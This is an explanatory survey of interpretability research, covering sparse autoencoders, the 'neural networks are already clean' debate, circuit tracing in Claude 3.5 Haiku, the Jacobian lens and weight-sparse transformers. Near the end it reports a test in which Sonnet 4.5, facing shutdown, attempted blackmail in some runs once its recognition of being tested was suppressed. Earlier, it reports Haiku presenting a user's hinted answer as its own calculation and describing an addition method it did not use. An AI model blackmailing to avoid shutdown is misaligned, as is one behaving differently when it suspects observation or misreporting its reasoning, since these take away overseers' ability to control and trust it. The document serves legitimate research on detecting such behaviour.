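Sparse autoencoders leave a lot out. Anthropic's missed up to 35% of the variation in Claude's activations, and roughly 65% of the entries in the largest dictionary never became active. Claude could name all the London boroughs, but the team found entries for only about 60% of them. At OpenAI, Leo Gao and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 16 million entries on GPT-4 in 2024. When they replaced GPT-4's activations with the autoencoder's version, the model did about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computation. Olah has worried that much of what networks contain may be "effectively unobservable dark matter" (quoted in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*).

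The dictionaries also vary. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the same layer of the language model Llama 3 8B with the same data, changing only the random starting weights. Only about 30% of the features were common to the different runs. If a dictionary listed the network's own parts, two runs should mostly agree. (They could also disagree because the network has far more features than either dictionary has room for, in which case each run finds a different selection.)

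Labels were less precise than they first looked. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes a feature labelled "God" that might also respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to God. For practical tasks such as lie detection, the dictionaries generally did no better than simpler methods such as probes.

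The most worrying result came from a control experiment in which sparse autoencoders were trained on untrained transformers with random weights, and the features got scores similar to those from trained models. One possible reason is that text itself consists of many rare things. Even a random network turns the word "bridge" into much the same activations each time, and an autoencoder can pick that out. Some features of trained models clearly reflect learned computation, but the usual average scores can't separate these from features that were already present in the text.

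### The V shape

Nick Cammarata, who helped introduce the cat-and-car neuron, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and the rest of the field misread it. The interpretability company Goodfire published the essay on 15 October 2026. Cammarata had looked at the grid of cats and cars hundreds of times before he spent a few seconds wondering what single thing the pictures might have in common. Pointed cat faces and car fronts seen at an angle both contain a V shape.

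This reading also fits responses that nobody would expect from "cats and cars". The neuron responds to foxes' faces, the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train. It doesn't respond to a Dobermann's face or a snail's shell, and round shapes suppress it. Cammarata found more than a hundred other neurons in InceptionV1 that detect a pose shared by different objects. He revised the essay on 30 October. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the new version clarifies that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, whose shared feature is the V shape.

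People can find something in common between almost any two pictures, so a unifying description isn't strong evidence by itself. A fair control would mix pictures from several neurons and measure how often people still find a single theme. The neuron's responses to foxes and pool tables are more persuasive, because a failure to respond to them would have counted against the V-shape reading.

Cammarata also reconsiders the circuit that seemed to store a car feature among dog neurons. If the network had stored the feature there, some later neuron should recover it from that combination of neurons, but he says none does. He knows of no other published example.

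He thinks that most apparent polysemanticity comes from what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts responding to new things during training, each related to something it already responded to. For example, one language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the finished neuron might well call the combination arbitrary. Another neuron responded to "pr", to some Bengali text, and to encoded web addresses that contained words beginning with "pr" when decoded.

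Under superposition, a lack of neurons forces unrelated things together, so shrinking a network should make its neurons more jumbled. If neurons instead group related things, as in recursive generalization, they should become coarser, with one neuron for all cars rather than several for particular kinds. Cammarata trained improved versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and reports that neurons in the smaller versions were coarser, not more jumbled. Almost no neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret. After he updated the architecture, without changing the size or the data, 99% to 100% were. He attributes the original network's hard-to-interpret neurons to an outdated design that made the later layers learn badly.

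This result suggests that an engineer can make a network easier to interpret by choosing a better architecture, although nobody can predict what neuron 55 will detect. But the result depends on what Cammarata counts as easy to interpret, and he calls the essay an informal working hypothesis.

A neuron's behaviour can be hard to predict even when the cause is benign. Someone who knew only that a neuron detected "iy" would not expect it to respond to "do it yourself".

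### From 1.7% to 90%

The figures that drew the most attention are for language models. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL interpretable. He now estimates that about 90% of what he calls neuron poles in Qwen3-32B, a newer model from Alibaba, have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%.

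The 2023 project, which Steven Bills and colleagues described in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, scored each label by how well GPT-4 could use it to predict the neuron's activations. GPT-4 first received passages of text with one neuron's activations and wrote a short label. A second run of GPT-4 received only the label and some text, and predicted how active the neuron would be on each token. The score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a useless label. The 1.7% were the neurons whose labels scored above 0.7.

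This test is demanding. Suppose a neuron is equally active on two words out of ten, "cat" and "car", and inactive on the other eight. The label "cats" correctly predicts its activity on nine of the ten words, but the correlation between predicted and actual activity is only 0.67, so the neuron fails. The label "cats and cars" would give a correlation of 1.

The 2026 audit instead counts how many jobs a neuron has. A neuron labelled "cats and cars" would get a perfect score on the 2023 test, but the audit would count it as having two jobs. A neuron with one job that GPT-4 couldn't describe would fail the 2023 test but could pass the audit. The result also depends on how many weak activations one counts. Cammarata's example is a Titanic neuron that also activates weakly for other voyages and steam engines. Some of its activations seemed unrelated to the ship only because the tool looked at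 earlier text and missed that "boat" came next. Counting only strong activations, he estimates that nearer 97% of neurons aren't arbitrary mixtures, though his samples are small, and he warns against taking any single score too seriously.

The audit counts poles because neurons in models like Qwen multiply two totals together, so their activations can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. Each sign is a pole, and the two poles can have different functions. Counting poles separately is a reasonable way to describe the neuron, but it hides the simplest kind of superposition. In the toy example above, one number stored a cat when positive and a car when negative, and it would count as clean because each pole has only one meaning.

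Cammarata also went back to the 2023 model. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL now seem to have one main meaning. The margin of error for a sample that size is about four percentage points, so chance can't explain the rise from 1.7%. Better training can't explain it either, because the network is the same. Cammarata now works with modern AI tools, which probably account for some of the rise. The rest comes from the change of question, and the two percentages don't show how much each contributed.

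Zvi Mowshowitz makes the same objection to the comparison in his newsletter, thezvi, though he considers the essay important. He also collects a range of reactions to it. An OpenAI employee known as roon posted that it might be remembered as a major moment in scientific history, while one observer said that interpretability researchers, including Leo Gao, merely thought it was fine.

IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that Nanda called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks the essay's definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. Yudkowsky responded with a parable and did not accept the conclusions. Mowshowitz's impression is that the essay slightly lowered Yudkowsky's estimate of the chance of an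 AI-caused catastrophe.

### Predicting a neuron from its description

A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, 2026), followed on 10 November and partly answers the complaint about loose definitions. AI agents wrote descriptions of neurons in the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Using only a description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

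In a harder test, the team switched a neuron off, which made the model worse, and then put back activations that the judge model had predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a method could repair. But this result applies only where the neuron is strongly active. Telling relevant passages from random text is also fairly easy, so a description could pass that test and still be wrong about borderline cases.

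Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. One neuron that mostly deals with Colorado has a rare second use for "tornado". Both words end in "ado", so judges could reasonably disagree about whether these are one use or two.

The paper concentrates on strong activations because weak ones seem to matter little. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, so its neurons are divided into groups called experts, and a router picks a few experts for each token. For each token, the team set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts to zero, and the loss rose by 2.9%. They call this rise modest, but by the scaling formula from earlier, training a model like Chinchilla with about a fifth of the computation would raise its loss by a similar proportion. The comparison is rough because the models and texts differ, but it suggests that the weak activations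 together contribute a fair amount to the model's performance.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong by a group called inneratom-ai, applied the same limit of 2.9% to 23 models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token, but a larger number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The number also rose in the three other families of ordinary, non-expert models, by a factor of 1.4 to 6. At one label per second, reading the labels of all the neurons that the largest Gemma model uses for a single token would take more than three days.

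The post is the group's first on the forum, and they haven't yet tested the claim about 90% of poles. In two other mixture-of-experts models, they found that much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which sorts tokens before they reach the neurons.

### Neurons, features or groups

Whether a neuron seems to have one meaning also depends on whether researchers examine what activates it or what it contributes. Whenever a neuron in a transformer is active, it adds the same list of numbers, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) therefore examines both. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the word "John". It becomes active for a password-cracking program (John the Ripper) and for the author of a Gospel (John the Evangelist), which seem unrelated if one looks only at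 what activates the neuron. An older automatic description of when the neuron is active doesn't mention John.

A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the sampled cases. Facts were still spread across neurons, and making the model get one wrong usually required changing many of them, though most of these were related to the fact. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used neurons to detect harmful text and found that they generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

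A small group of neurons may be a better unit of analysis than a single one. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) tests whether a group in Llama-3.1-8B is necessary for a behaviour and sufficient to produce it within a layer. It reports that groups of at most 128 neurons passed both tests in at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts. The successes included grammatical agreement, fixed phrases, copying and arithmetic. On the other prompts, the method found no passing group that small.

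Researchers also combine units into circuits. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a circuit as a part of the network's graph of computations whose nodes can be either components of the network or features. Neurons belong to the network itself, so two teams studying the same model will at least be studying the same parts. Features from a dictionary can capture something spread over many neurons, but training the dictionary again may produce different features.

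Nanda's other objection applies to both. Even if every part has an accurate label, the parts may together do something that no label describes. In his deliberately absurd example, a neuron for pointed objects and a neuron for socks form part of a plan to take over the world when both are active. GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons form about 47 billion pairs, and nobody can check them all, let alone the larger groups. Something similar has already happened on a small scale in networks that learned modular addition. Researchers could describe most of the neurons as simple waves well before Yip and colleagues discovered that the neurons were jointly estimating an integral.

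## Claude 3.5 Haiku: following one answer through a large model

In March 2025 Anthropic published two papers that trace how features combine to produce an answer in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released the previous October. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it. The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of features joined by arrows that show how much each feature contributed to the next.

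### From a model to a graph

The team first built a readable substitute for the model's neurons. A sparse autoencoder only rewrites the activations at one place, so they trained a transcoder instead, which takes what goes into a layer of neurons and predicts what comes out. In their version, the cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the neurons' output at that layer and every later one:

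$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell}$ is the strengths of the features there, and $\hat y^{\ell}$ is the predicted output of the neurons. JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Haiku's transcoder had 30 million features, of which an average of about 235 were active per token.

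Replacing the neurons with the transcoder gives a replacement model, a rough copy of the original. For a small 18-layer test model, the copy's most likely next token matched the original's half the time, on prompts that the original got right but without great confidence. The team therefore added error nodes for each prompt they studied, which supply whatever the transcoder missed. With these nodes, the copy's output on that prompt exactly matches the original's. Nobody can interpret an error node, but its size shows how much of the computation remains unexplained.

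They also froze the attention pattern, which sets how much each token draws on each earlier one, at the values from the original run. They did this because it is hard to divide up credit when quantities multiply. If 3 × 4 gives 12, there is no good answer to how much of the 12 came from the 3. If the 4 is fixed, the result is simply a multiple of the 3. With attention and some rescaling held fixed, the total input to a feature $t$ is a plain sum over earlier nodes $s$:

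$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\,w_{s \to t}$$

Each term is one arrow in the graph. As a made-up example, suppose a "Texas" feature has strength 2 and a weight of 0.9 towards a "say Austin" feature. A "capital" feature has strength 1.5 and a weight of 0.6 towards the same feature, and an error node adds 0.3. The contributions are 1.8, 0.9 and 0.3, so the "Texas" feature supplies 60% of the total.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. A pruning program drops the nodes that matter least to the answer. This typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. People then label the remaining features based on the texts that activate them, and group similar ones by hand.

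The graph describes the substitute, so the team also tested it on the real model. They set a group of features to a negative value, or inserted features from another prompt, and checked whether the output changed as the graph predicted. They fixed their labels and groups before running these tests, which guards against choosing labels to suit the results. But they usually tried several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect. The tests are therefore better evidence that a group affects the answer than of how large its effect normally is.

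### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Haiku answers "Austin" when given a sentence that ends "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". It could have memorized a link between the two cities, or it could have first identified the state as Texas and then found its capital.

The graph contains two routes from Dallas to Austin. In one, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". A weaker set of arrows runs directly from Dallas to Austin.

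When the team suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, but the features for saying a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, it gave answers that weren't capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, taken from a run of the same sentence with Oakland instead of Dallas, the model answered "Sacramento".

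The swap is the best of these tests because its predicted result is a specific wrong answer. If the model relied only on a memorized Dallas–Austin link, the swap should not have produced Sacramento. The team also swapped in places that aren't US states, which sometimes required a stronger intervention, so the pathway may be partly specialized for states.

### A rhyme chosen before the line

A language model produces one token at a time, so it might not look for a rhyme until the end of a line of verse. Lindsey and colleagues expected Haiku to do this when they asked it for a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

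In the graph, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the line break, before the second line began. Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" had activated them. The "rabbit" features also promoted the word "like" in the middle of the line, through features for comparisons, so they affected the words leading up to the ending.

Suppressing "rabbit" at the line break made the model write a different line that ended naturally in "habit". Inserting a feature for "green" from another poem changed the ending too, but only at the line break. The same push at other tokens had no effect. Across 25 other poems, inserting "rabbit" or "green" gave a line with the intended ending 70% of the time. (One of the published successes ends in "hare", so the count may be a little generous.)

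The team calls this planning, which seems fair because the mechanism holds two candidate endings and shapes the earlier words to fit one of them. They found features for a planned word in only about half the poems they examined. In the others, the model may have improvised, or the transcoder may have lacked the right features.

### 36 + 59

Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two paths at once. On the approximate path, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. The other path handles only the last digits, and there a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" activates a feature for sums ending in 5. The answer is 95, the number ending in 5 that is nearest to 92. This works without carrying as long as the approximate path is off by less than 5.

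The "6 plus 9" feature works like an entry in a memorized table, and Ameisen and colleagues show why the model needs such a step. Suppose one feature only added a contribution from each number and had to be active for every sum equal to 5. Its total would have to be positive for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The same four contributions make up the totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so at least one of those totals must also be positive, and the feature would respond to a sum of 4 or 6 too.

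When the team suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model output 98, as if both numbers ended in 9. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 9, it output 91, although treating both numbers as ending in 6 should have given 92. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact numbers.

When asked how it got 95, Haiku described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. The team traced the answer again within that conversation and found the same two paths. The 98 fits both accounts, since someone who carries would also get 98 from 39 + 59. Stronger evidence comes from suppressing the last-digit features, which left the approximate path mostly intact. In the school method, the tens depend on the carried 1, so disrupting the last digits should also disrupt the tens.

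Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to add and learned to explain addition separately, and that it learned to explain by imitating explanations people had written. If so, its description is a plausible account of how a person adds, produced without special access to how Haiku does it.

The same "6 plus 9" feature was also active in places with no visible sum. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped the model predict the year 1995, because the year of each volume is 1959 plus the volume number. Replacing it with a "9 plus 9" feature changed the prediction to 1998.

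Concurrent work by Kantamneni and Tegmark found that language models use circles to add, much like the small networks trained on modular addition. Ameisen and colleagues consider the two accounts largely compatible, but features such as "starts with 95" don't fit a description in terms of waves. Researchers do not yet agree on one account of the algorithm, even for two-digit sums.

### How much of the model a graph covers

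The three examples are successes. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they say that even for those prompts they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

Part of the loss comes from the transcoder, which failed to reproduce roughly 22% of what Haiku's neurons put out. The missing output can be important. When someone disguised a request for malware with scrambled capitals and spelling, Haiku refused, but almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, which stands for output the transcoder missed, so the team couldn't trace where the refusal came from.

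Pruning then makes the graph easier to read but less complete. In one graph of how the smaller test model completes an acronym, 236 nodes covered 87% of the important influences, 55 nodes covered 70%, and 27 covered 58%.

Freezing attention leaves a bigger gap. Haiku correctly picked option B, 1945, when asked in which year the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature marking the token after "(B)" as part of the correct answer, but it didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. That step depended on where the model attended, which the method doesn't explain. Ameisen and colleagues write that this makes the graphs "essentially useless" in many cases. The graphs also omit inactive features by default, although a model may answer a question because the features that would have made it say it doesn't know were suppressed.

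The error nodes guarantee that the copy's output matches the original's, but the copy may reach that output by different steps, so a complete graph can still be wrong about the mechanism. To test this, Ameisen and colleagues made the same small changes in the copy and in the original and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, scoring about 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement. The differences then grew with every layer, and the sizes of the effects diverged badly. Larger transcoders, which reproduce the activations better, did slightly worse on this test.

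Some of this unfaithfulness comes from making the graph easier to read. For one prompt about Copenhagen, transcoders trained separately for each layer produced a chain of seven similar Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer version reduced them to features in the first layer. The shorter graph is much easier to follow. But if the real model passes the signal through seven layers, the graph can't explain the results of intervening halfway.

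Each graph also covers only one prompt. The team looked for general rules in the fixed weights between features, but millions of features share the residual stream, and many pairs have large weights between them even though they are never active together. Restricting the search to features active on two-digit sums worked well, but for language in general, most of the connections were hard to understand. Counting which features recur across prompts is not enough either, because in twelve prompts that Haiku completed with the word "during", no feature was active in all twelve.

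### Explaining an answer and forecasting one

To make an attribution graph, researchers run the model, pick a token it produced and trace backwards from it. The graph therefore explains an answer they already have. Running the model is also the quicker way to get an answer, since it takes moments, while an experienced person needs an hour or two to understand the graph.

A good explanation can still help researchers predict related cases. In one problem, Haiku was asked to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and the user claimed to have got 4. Haiku can't calculate that cosine. According to the graph, it divided the user's 4 by 5 and presented 0.8 as its own intermediate result. If so, a different hint should change the "calculation", and it did. The model's reasoning consistently ended at the answer the user suggested. In a matching problem that needed only the square root of 64, the graph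 showed a real calculation, and changing the hint didn't change the result. Ordinary testing could have found the same pattern, but the team knew from the graph which test to run.

The poem allows a shorter-range forecast. In the half of poems where features at the line break indicate the next line's likely last word, someone watching those features could name that word before the model wrote the line.

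A developer can't use these findings to predict what Haiku will do on a prompt unlike those already traced, and nobody derived its two-path method of addition from the model's design. The researchers also write that if their tools found nothing wrong with a model, that should only slightly reduce the suspicion that it is dangerous, because the tools could easily have missed the problem.

### Outside Anthropic

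Anthropic doesn't release Claude's weights, so other researchers have had to apply the method to open models. Neuronpedia, a public platform for interpretability research, hosts replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind. *circuit-tracer*, a free software package on PyPI, computes and displays the graph for any model that has trained transcoders, and lets users change the values of features and see how the output changes.

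This automates the calculation but leaves much of the interpretation to people. In the 2025 work, Ameisen and colleagues tried several automatic ways of grouping features, and none could produce all the groups they needed. They also found human labels more reliable than automatic ones, but human labels could still be wrong. They at first mistook the "6 plus 9" feature for one that detects any sum ending in 5.

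### Words the model is ready to say

In July 2026 Anthropic published a method for reading a model's intermediate steps without a transcoder. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for activations that tend to make a model output a particular word, either immediately or later. They mostly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a larger and newer model than Claude 3.5 Haiku.

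They call their tool the Jacobian lens. It measures how a tiny change to the residual stream at one layer and token would change the final layer at that token or a later one, and averages this over a thousand texts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and then applying the model's usual output step gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are those the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to say. Averaging separates this general tendency from the activation's effect in one text. Researchers compute $J_\ell$ once and can then use it on any prompt, whereas they have to build a new attribution graph for each prompt. They can use $J_\ell$ to learn which concepts are present, but not which parts of the network put them there.

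When Sonnet 4.5 was asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, though the word appeared in neither the question nor the answer. Swapping the lens's direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions like this, such swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in Haiku 4.5.

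Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers directly, to check whether the "ant" direction had worked only because it already contained some of "6". The animal swap took effect earlier than the answer swap, by about 17% of the network's depth, which suggests that the model used the animal to find the number. They also repeated the rhyme experiment, with a planned "fight" in place of "rabbit", and got a similar result. This is useful support for the 2025 finding because it comes from another model and doesn't depend on a transcoder.

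At most about 10% of the variation in the activations lay along these word directions, but this part affected the answer more than the rest did. The team built representations of the unspoken steps without using the lens, split each into the part along the word directions and the remainder, and swapped the two parts separately. Swapping the word part changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%, and in only 6% when the team stopped it from re-creating the word part in later layers.

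Some tasks didn't depend on the word directions at all. The team gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the lens directions:

| Task | Normal answer | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
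| Detect an inserted French sentence | Yes | Yes |

In a broader test, the researchers removed the ten strongest word directions at each token. This hardly affected performance on multiple-choice questions and judgements of grammar. Accuracy dropped sharply on questions that needed an unspoken intermediate step, falling almost to zero when the directions were removed across the widest range of layers. Performance on school mathematics problems held up much better when the model could write out its working, probably because the written text stored what the model would otherwise have had to keep in its activations.

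The lens handles only concepts that are single tokens, and swaps often failed for number words. Because the team defined the directions by their effect on the model's output, it is unsurprising that they control what the model reports, and their effect on unspoken reasoning is more informative.

The paper's title and its comparison with the brain attracted more argument than the measurements. In global workspace theory, the brain makes a small part of its activity available to many processes at once, and this is the part that people can report and reason with. Anthropic invited responses from outside experts, including two of the theory's developers, and introduces them in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The two developers, Dehaene and Naccache (2026), explain in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that they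 had several rounds of discussion with Anthropic's Jack Lindsey while the paper was still being revised, partly in response to their questions. Their commentary is therefore well informed, but it isn't an independent review.

Gurnee and colleagues concede that a transformer lacks much of what the theory describes in the brain. It has no obviously separate processors competing for access, and information passes forward through the layers once instead of circulating. They take no position on whether the model has experiences. An outside explainer, Hugging Face's *J-Space*, concludes that the results demonstrate neither the presence nor the absence of subjective experience.

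The most important experiment for predicting behaviour tested whether Sonnet 4.5 would attempt blackmail. The model played an office assistant that learns from emails that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down. It never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, but the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" while the model was still reading the emails. When the team removed the directions for about 30 such words, the share of runs in which the model said the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs.

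The model still declined in most runs, often on ethical grounds, so recognizing the test was only part of the reason for its good behaviour. Removing 30 directions may also have altered more than the model's recognition of the test. Still, the unaltered runs alone gave no sign that the model could attempt blackmail in this scenario.

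## Compiled and weight-sparse networks: building a model to be readable

Anthropic's researchers had to search for Haiku's method of addition because nobody had chosen it. People can avoid that search by writing the algorithm themselves and calculating weights that carry it out. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that does this calculation. A compiler translates human-readable code into a form a machine can run, and Tracr translates it into transformer weights without any training.

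### A program turned into weights

One of their example programs works out, at each position in a text, what fraction of the letters so far are "x". It marks every x with 1 and every other letter with 0, then averages the marks up to that position. For the input "xacx" it gives:

| Letter | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fraction so far | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The program is written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. Tracr turns an operation on a single position, such as marking an x, into a layer of neurons. It uses attention for an operation that selects several positions and averages their values. Each variable gets its own place in the residual stream, which in this network has 14 numbers per letter. Twelve of them encode the input, one holds the mark and one holds the fraction. Someone who has read the program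 can therefore predict all 14 numbers at every layer before running the network.

Lindner and colleagues also compiled programs that sort numbers and check whether parentheses balance. They understand these networks as well as Deep Blue's engineers understood Deep Blue, but only because someone knew how to write the programs. Nobody knows how to write a program that continues an arbitrary sentence well, which is why developers train language models instead. RASP programs also give one definite answer, while a language model has to output probabilities. Lindner and colleagues doubt that anyone will ever compile a full language model this way.

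Even a little training can make the program an unreliable guide to how the network works. Compiled networks have a larger residual stream than they need, so the team trained a single matrix to compress it into fewer numbers and left all the other weights unchanged. The fraction program worked as well with six numbers as with 14. The sorting program also stayed almost perfectly accurate, but its layers' outputs had a similarity of only about 0.8 to the original's, where 1 is a perfect match. The original represented each number's target position by setting one entry in a list to 1, while the compressed version seems to have represented it as the size of a single number. The encoding changed even though the training penalized any departure from the original layer outputs.

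Compiled networks are still useful for testing interpretability tools, because researchers can compare a tool's explanation with the program the network was compiled from. But these networks are unusually tidy, so Lindner and colleagues treat passing such a test as a minimum standard.

### Training with most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero, so that the models would be easier to trace. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They began with all the weights and gradually lowered the share they kept, to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. With so few connections per neuron, a model can't easily spread a concept over hundreds of neurons.

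To find circuits, the team wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two next tokens. They gave each node, such as a neuron or an attention channel, a switch. Switching a node off froze its activation at its average over the training data. A program then searched for the settings that minimized

$$L_{\text{task}} + c\,k$$

where $L_{\text{task}}$ is the loss on the task, $k$ is the number of nodes still on and $c$ sets how much each node costs. They looked for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86%.

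These circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in dense (ordinary) models with the same overall loss on Python code. The team measured size mainly by the number of connections, and a dense model has a weight for nearly every possible connection, so some of the difference follows directly from the constraint. Conversely, when the team switched off only the circuit and left the rest of the network intact, performance on the task dropped sharply.

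In Python, a string of text must end with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, and the clearest circuit chooses that closing mark. The circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections. In the first layer of neurons, one neuron is positive on either kind of opening quote, and another is positive on a double quote and negative on a single one. When the string is about to end, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening quote and copies the second neuron's signal from there. The model closes with a double quote if the copied signal is positive and a single quote if it is negative.

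Gao and colleagues used their explanation of another circuit to predict mistakes that they hadn't yet seen. The model must close a list with one bracket, or with two if the list sits inside another. The circuit marks every opening bracket, averages the marks over all the tokens so far, and outputs two brackets if the average is high enough. With made-up numbers, one opening bracket in 10 tokens gives 0.1 and two give 0.2. But two in 40 tokens give only 0.05, so the model should close a long nested list with only one bracket. It did, even with every node switched back on. Unmatched brackets in a comment before a simple list caused the opposite error, and the model closed the list with two. Dense models of similar ability also made mistakes on the long lists.

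The researchers manually studied circuits that they chose for their apparent simplicity, and each circuit took about a day's work. On harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several nodes that also did other things. When Leo Gao announced the work on the Alignment Forum, Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale to something like a model's high-level goals, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels. The researchers concede that complex behaviours could produce enormous circuits or have no simple description.

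The small circuits may also not be faithful. A node frozen at its average sends a constant signal, but in the working network its signal varies and may interfere with the circuit. A stricter test replaces the supposedly irrelevant activations with ones from other texts, and Gao and colleagues say that their circuits don't fully pass it. Jacob Drori reproduced their main results in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* and found evidence that the circuits don't match the model's true computations. The successful predictions about brackets suggest that the bracket circuit, at least, captures part of the model's real computation.

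### What readability costs

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of the same ability, partly because AI chips are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers. Nvidia's H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second on such blocks, but only about 60 trillion on its general-purpose circuits. If the nonzero weights are scattered, the chip either multiplies many zeros or uses the slower circuits. Gao and colleagues think better software could make sparse models more efficient, but never as efficient as dense ones.

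The constraint also makes the model less capable. In a network of fixed size, setting more weights to zero makes circuits smaller but raises the loss. Widening the network while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same improves both circuit size and loss. But the team could not keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* still described this as a challenge in November 2026. In *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao calls the training expense "a terrible cost" that he accepts because the resulting circuits are so clean.

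Other designs are more efficient. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) builds features into a model the size of GPT-2 using a fixed mathematical rule, and reports a "modest interpretability tax". *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes models trained with a list of concepts that the researchers had fixed beforehand. Training this way took slightly more computation to reach a given loss, and the increase didn't grow with scale over a thousandfold range of computation.

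Designers of such a model know in advance what some of its parts will represent, which nobody knew about neuron 55 in InceptionV1. But the concepts were mostly topics of passages, and knowing that a model treats a passage as law doesn't explain how it reaches a legal conclusion. This kind of readability is easier to achieve partly because it covers less of what the model does.

Research on weight-sparse models has moved from explaining circuits to explaining single weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights can be explained one at a time, a far larger share than in dense models. One of the models it examines came from Gao's team.

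### Linking a sparse model to a dense one

Sparse models are too inefficient to replace commercial models, so Gao and colleagues tried using a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges" that translate each model's activations into the other's at every layer. The goal was for a text to pass through some layers of one model, cross a bridge, and continue through the other model with little change in the prediction.

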